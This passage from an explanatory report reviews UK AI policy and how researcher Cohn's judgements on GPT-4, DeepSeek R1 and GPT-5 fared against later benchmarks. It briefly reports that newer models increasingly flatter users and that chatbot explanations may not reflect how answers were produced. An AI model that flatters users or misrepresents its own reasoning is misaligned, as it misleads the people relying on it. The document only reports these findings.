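Cohn noted in 2023 that governments had planned two more summits within a year. Seoul hosted the first in May 2024, but the Paris summit was delayed until February 2025, and Britain and the United States declined to sign its declaration. One lasting result of Bletchley is the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Sunak had proposed something similar, modelled on the United Nations' climate panel. Britain also signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI in September 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not set tests for frontier models.

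The government now hopes to agree common safeguards through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want this agreement before they introduce a law at home. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised a "new global code". In October 2023, Cohn asked for negotiations to start because he expected them to be slow, and three years later he has been proved right. Waiting for them could delay a British law for years more.

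### Chatbots and human control

The European Union has adopted the disclosure rule that Cohn wanted. Its AI Act requires providers, from 2 August 2026, to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Britain does not appear to have an equivalent general rule. Its new child-safety rules, the first due in spring 2027, are mainly about social media, though the *Fact sheet* (2026) from DCMS, the digital and culture department, also mentions measures on AI chatbots.

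Far more people use these systems now than when Cohn commented. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults use them too, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship. Disclosure helps people who might mistake a company's chatbot for a member of staff, but it does much less for a lonely teenager who already knows the friend is a machine. Cohn's other request, for public education, may matter more in that case.

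On human control, Narayan told Parliament that people were using AI agents more widely and "with less human oversight", and that serious incidents were becoming more likely. The government is drawing up plans to respond to such incidents. It is also using frontier AI in its own defences. Two pilot programmes found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments' software.

### Skills and visas

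It is too early to say whether Britain will meet the 2030 skills target. In June 2025 the government and large technology companies announced plans to teach 7.5 million workers to use AI, but such short courses do not produce the researchers Cohn was worried about. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that the state could not manage AI safety without the right skills, and that AISI's access to talent needed protecting. Training more researchers at home will not help much by the deadline, because a student who began a four-year PhD in autumn 2026 will finish in autumn 2030, and any later intake will miss it. Britain will have to find the other researchers it needs by retraining people or recruiting them from abroad.

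## What has Cohn said about new AI models, and have his judgements held up?

Cohn wants people to check AI's work because he thinks LLMs are unreliable. He gave technical reasons for this view in his comments on GPT-4, DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-5. His warnings about reliability have held up fairly well, but some of the limits he described disappeared within about a year.

### GPT-4, March 2023

Cohn told the Science Media Centre that GPT-4 was a "step change" from earlier models, particularly because it accepted images as well as text. But he complained that OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design, training method and training data secret, so outside scientists could evaluate it only by giving it questions and looking at the answers. Maria Liakata made the same complaint and pointed out that OpenAI had released this information for earlier models.

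He also doubted the explanations that chatbots give for their answers. In his recent tests of commonsense reasoning, ChatGPT's explanations had often contradicted its answers or themselves. For instance, a chatbot might say that a ball fits in a box and then explain that the ball is wider than the box. Cohn concluded that such explanations "do not really reveal the underlying computations". If so, a user who checks an answer by reading the explanation may be relying on reasoning that the chatbot didn't use to produce the answer.

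These tests used ChatGPT, and Cohn said it would be interesting to see whether GPT-4 did better. He expected it to reason better than its predecessors, but not as reliably as a "truly intelligent agent". He thought such an agent would also learn from experience, which OpenAI admitted GPT-4 did not do.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

R1 is a reasoning model, an LLM that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent one, o1, four months earlier. R1 caused a sensation because DeepSeek seemed to have built it cheaply and without Nvidia's most advanced chips, which American export rules kept out of China. Nvidia's share price fell 17% in a day.

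Cohn thought the lack of new chips had driven DeepSeek to use older ones more efficiently, and he expected Western companies to look for similar savings. He warned the Science Media Centre that nobody had independently confirmed the training costs. His caution was sensible, because DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million was for V3, the model it based R1 on, and probably covered only the final round of training, as Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University said in *Chinese AI Model Shocks the World*.

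Cohn saw no evidence that this efficiency brought AGI any closer. He said LLMs still hallucinated and still didn't know what they knew and what they didn't. He conceded that they seemed to have improved at reasoning about space, time and other people's minds. In his preliminary experiments, though, R1 was weaker than o1 at some kinds of spatial reasoning, and after more tests later in 2025 he still considered o1 superior. He called R1 "a wake-up call" but said it would not make a huge difference in the long run.

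### GPT-5, August 2025

Cohn judged GPT-5 from OpenAI's livestream, which left him "underwhelmed". He was impressed that GPT-5 could write the software for a whole website, if this worked in general, and welcomed the claimed safety improvements. But he told the Science Media Centre that the model was "not a real step change" and that the advance was no bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In 2023 he had called GPT-4 a step change, so his standard seems to have risen.

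Jeff Dalton, by then at the University of Edinburgh, agreed that the jump was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but he was more enthusiastic. He cited OpenAI's figures, in which the share of conversations with hallucinations fell from over 20% to under 5%. Mike Cook was more sceptical than Cohn and said AGI "as we understand it" was impossible. Cohn believes human brains are biological machines, so a machine could in principle be intelligent, but he thinks this will take more than LLMs.

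Cohn's comment on GPT-5 contains most of his technical case. He said that LLMs hallucinate because they produce text by statistical prediction, and he found it hard to imagine a complete fix. He also said that they cannot learn "on the go" after training, that developers have run short of new data, and that LLM-written text has contaminated the data on the web. In his view, AGI will also need to learn from the physical world and to reason reliably with symbols, as the programs in his field do.

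### What his own tests found

In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025), Cohn and Robert Blackwell of the Turing Institute gave 28 LLMs up to 5,760 questions about compass directions, such as where a lake is if someone is walking along its east shore (to the west). A program generated the questions from six templates, varying the directions, the traveller and the means of travel. The best model, o1, got 92% right, compared with 60% for the best model a year earlier and 12.5% for guessing.

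Cohn and Blackwell concluded that no model was completely reliable. The mode of travel sometimes affected the answers, though it has no bearing on where a lake is. But o1's remaining errors are weaker evidence of unreliability than they look. It scored only 55% on the one template about a road, which supplied a sixth of the questions, so most of its mistakes must come from that template. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledged that the wording of the road questions was potentially ambiguous, though they doubted that this fully explained the poor scores.

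Their other studies use the Region Connection Calculus, a system for describing spatial relations that Cohn helped to invent. If a puddle touches a flowerbed that is well inside a garden, at least part of the puddle must be in the garden, but the rest may extend beyond it. For each problem like this, a model has to name every possible relation between the first and third regions, and no others.

*Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2024) tested six models on 49 such problems, repeating each problem 30 times. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was completely right 35% of the time. All six did worse when made-up words such as "fablon" replaced the usual names of the relations, which suggested that they were relying on training text about the calculus. Cohn and Blackwell took this as evidence that LLMs cannot reason well about space from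 first principles.

Newer models did much better. In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) tested 32 models on a benchmark of 1,806 questions about nine systems for describing space and time. GPT-5 made one mistake in 192 attempts at problems like the puddle, although these included some easier ones that the 2024 study had left out. On the whole benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from January 2024, scored 6% and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 92%. Cohn and Blackwell called the improvement "extraordinary". They also found that made-up names now generally made little difference to o1, the model they tested on a longer version of the benchmark, and said there was evidence that models could generalise, which is Cohn's clearest concession so far.

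R1 did better than Cohn's earlier remarks would suggest. It scored 72%, was the only model in the top ten that anyone can download, and seems to have finished just ahead of o1.

The best models still made odd mistakes. On the hardest of the nine systems, GPT-5.2 got 78% of answers right, but only 67% of the questions right in all three runs. Some models invented relations that don't exist. Cohn and Blackwell pointed out that conventional reasoning programs would score 100% if somebody translated the questions for them, and argued that LLMs should have to meet the same standard. That is fair if an LLM replaces such a program, but it is a poor test of how close LLMs are to AGI, because most people would find these problems hard too. The study also included no models released in 2026.

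### What later models overtook

In his GPT-5 comment Cohn mentioned ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed as a test of progress towards AGI. GPT-5 trailed Grok 4, which scored only 15.9%. The technology firm IntuitionLabs records a score of 54% in December 2025 and 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Cohn quoted the 2025 score accurately, but it was little guide to what LLMs could do 15 months later.

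AI improved even faster at mathematics. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. By November AI had helped to prove results that had defeated mathematicians for generations. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a computer-checked result on the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It also mentions a reported formalisation (a computer-checkable version) of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. In 2023 Cohn said that models like GPT had "always struggled with reasoning tasks". Models can still reason unreliably, but long and difficult arguments are no longer beyond them.

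Cohn's point about data has also held up poorly. He thought GPT-5's modest progress was "probably not surprising", given the shortage of new data, but models have improved a great deal since then. New human writing may well be scarce, but developers have found other things to train on. In an early example, DeepSeek gave R1 problems with known solutions and had algorithms grade its attempts, so it could learn from its own successes without more human writing. Dalton said that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 partly on problems that earlier models had generated. These methods suit mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but are harder to use for subjects in which experts disagree about what a good answer is.

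### What still stands

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether models that can do advanced mathematics also reliably answer easy questions. The team includes Ryan Burnell, who led the 2023 *Science* paper on test results that Cohn co-wrote. The test has 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%.

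This supports Cohn's complaint about reliability, with two reservations. First, much of the drop would occur even if mistakes were scattered at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Second, Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for their "shock value" (how surprising it is when a leading model fails), so the test does not show how often models fail in ordinary use. Still, somebody who relies on a model for the same job every day needs it to be right each time.

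Hallucination has become less common, but it still happens. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that the Google model's 4.2% rate on a test of factual questions was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article by Губайловский, reports that researchers at Stanford University found that the newest models hardly ever invent references. Nearly half of the weaknesses the researchers examined had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. A few had got worse, including the tendency to flatter users.

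Cohn said only that hallucination would probably never be solved completely, and that still looks right. He explained that LLMs predict text statistically, which is a reason to expect some false statements but doesn't let us estimate how many. Better training has made false statements much rarer, even though the models still work by prediction.

Rarer mistakes can also do more harm, as Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI argued when GPT-4 came out. People check a chatbot that goes wrong one time in ten. If it goes wrong one time in a thousand, they may never see it happen, and start trusting it with their emails and investments. This may be part of what is happening in American courts. Voss cites a public tracker that had listed 1,598 cases involving citations made up by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Many lawyers evidently weren't checking the citations, though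 the rise doesn't mean the models got worse, since more lawyers were presumably using AI by then.

### Can models learn after training?

Cohn called the inability to learn on the go a "fundamental problem" with deep learning, the method behind LLMs, because deep learning needs so much data and training. The best test of this kind of learning so far is probably ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things.

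ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra solved almost all of these games in its best set-up. About 500 members of the public had played the games earlier, and on 96% of levels Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. So an LLM can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from very little experience, which no one would expect from Cohn's explanation.

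Astra used stored records to do this. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. A person who has played 50 games is usually better at the next one, but this test does not show that Astra gained anything lasting from playing. So Cohn may still be right that LLMs don't learn from experience as people do. It is unclear how much this matters, because a model with good enough notes might manage without that kind of learning.

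### Does AGI need contact with the physical world?

Cohn argued that LLMs are not embodied, even when their training includes video. Some evidence from *Humanity's First Exam* fits this. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. But a model might overcome this weakness by training on more images, without controlling a robot. Cohn's own compass tests also show how well LLMs can reason about space without a body.

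The answer depends partly on the definition of AGI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. That presumably includes plumbing, so AGI in this sense would need some kind of body, whereas an AI that only had to match people at office work might not. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

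### Do proof checkers support his case for symbolic reasoning?

Some of the recent mathematical proofs involve the kind of program that Cohn's field develops. Lean, the best-known proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from explicit logical rules. An LLM can write a proof in Lean's language, check which steps Lean rejects, and try again, so hallucinated steps don't end up in the accepted proof.

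Cohn's call for reliable symbolic reasoning looks prescient here, because a symbolic program checks the finished proof, so mathematicians can trust it without trusting the LLM. But the LLM does more than he seems to have had in mind. In earlier experiments on spatial puzzles that Cohn and Blackwell describe, an LLM only translated each question into logic, and a conventional program worked out the answer, almost always correctly. In the new mathematics, the LLM does the hard part, which is coming up with the argument.

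LLMs can also make symbolic tools for themselves. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for the rules of each game. When allowed to run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. Cohn was probably right that symbolic reasoning would matter, but it may be less of an obstacle to AGI than he thought, because researchers may not have to build it separately.

The proof checker Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, so a mistake in translating the original problem can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Cohn and Blackwell similarly point out that when an LLM translates a problem for a reasoning program, one mistranslated fact can spoil the result. Most of what people ask chatbots, such as whether to see a doctor about a rash, can't be expressed in Lean.
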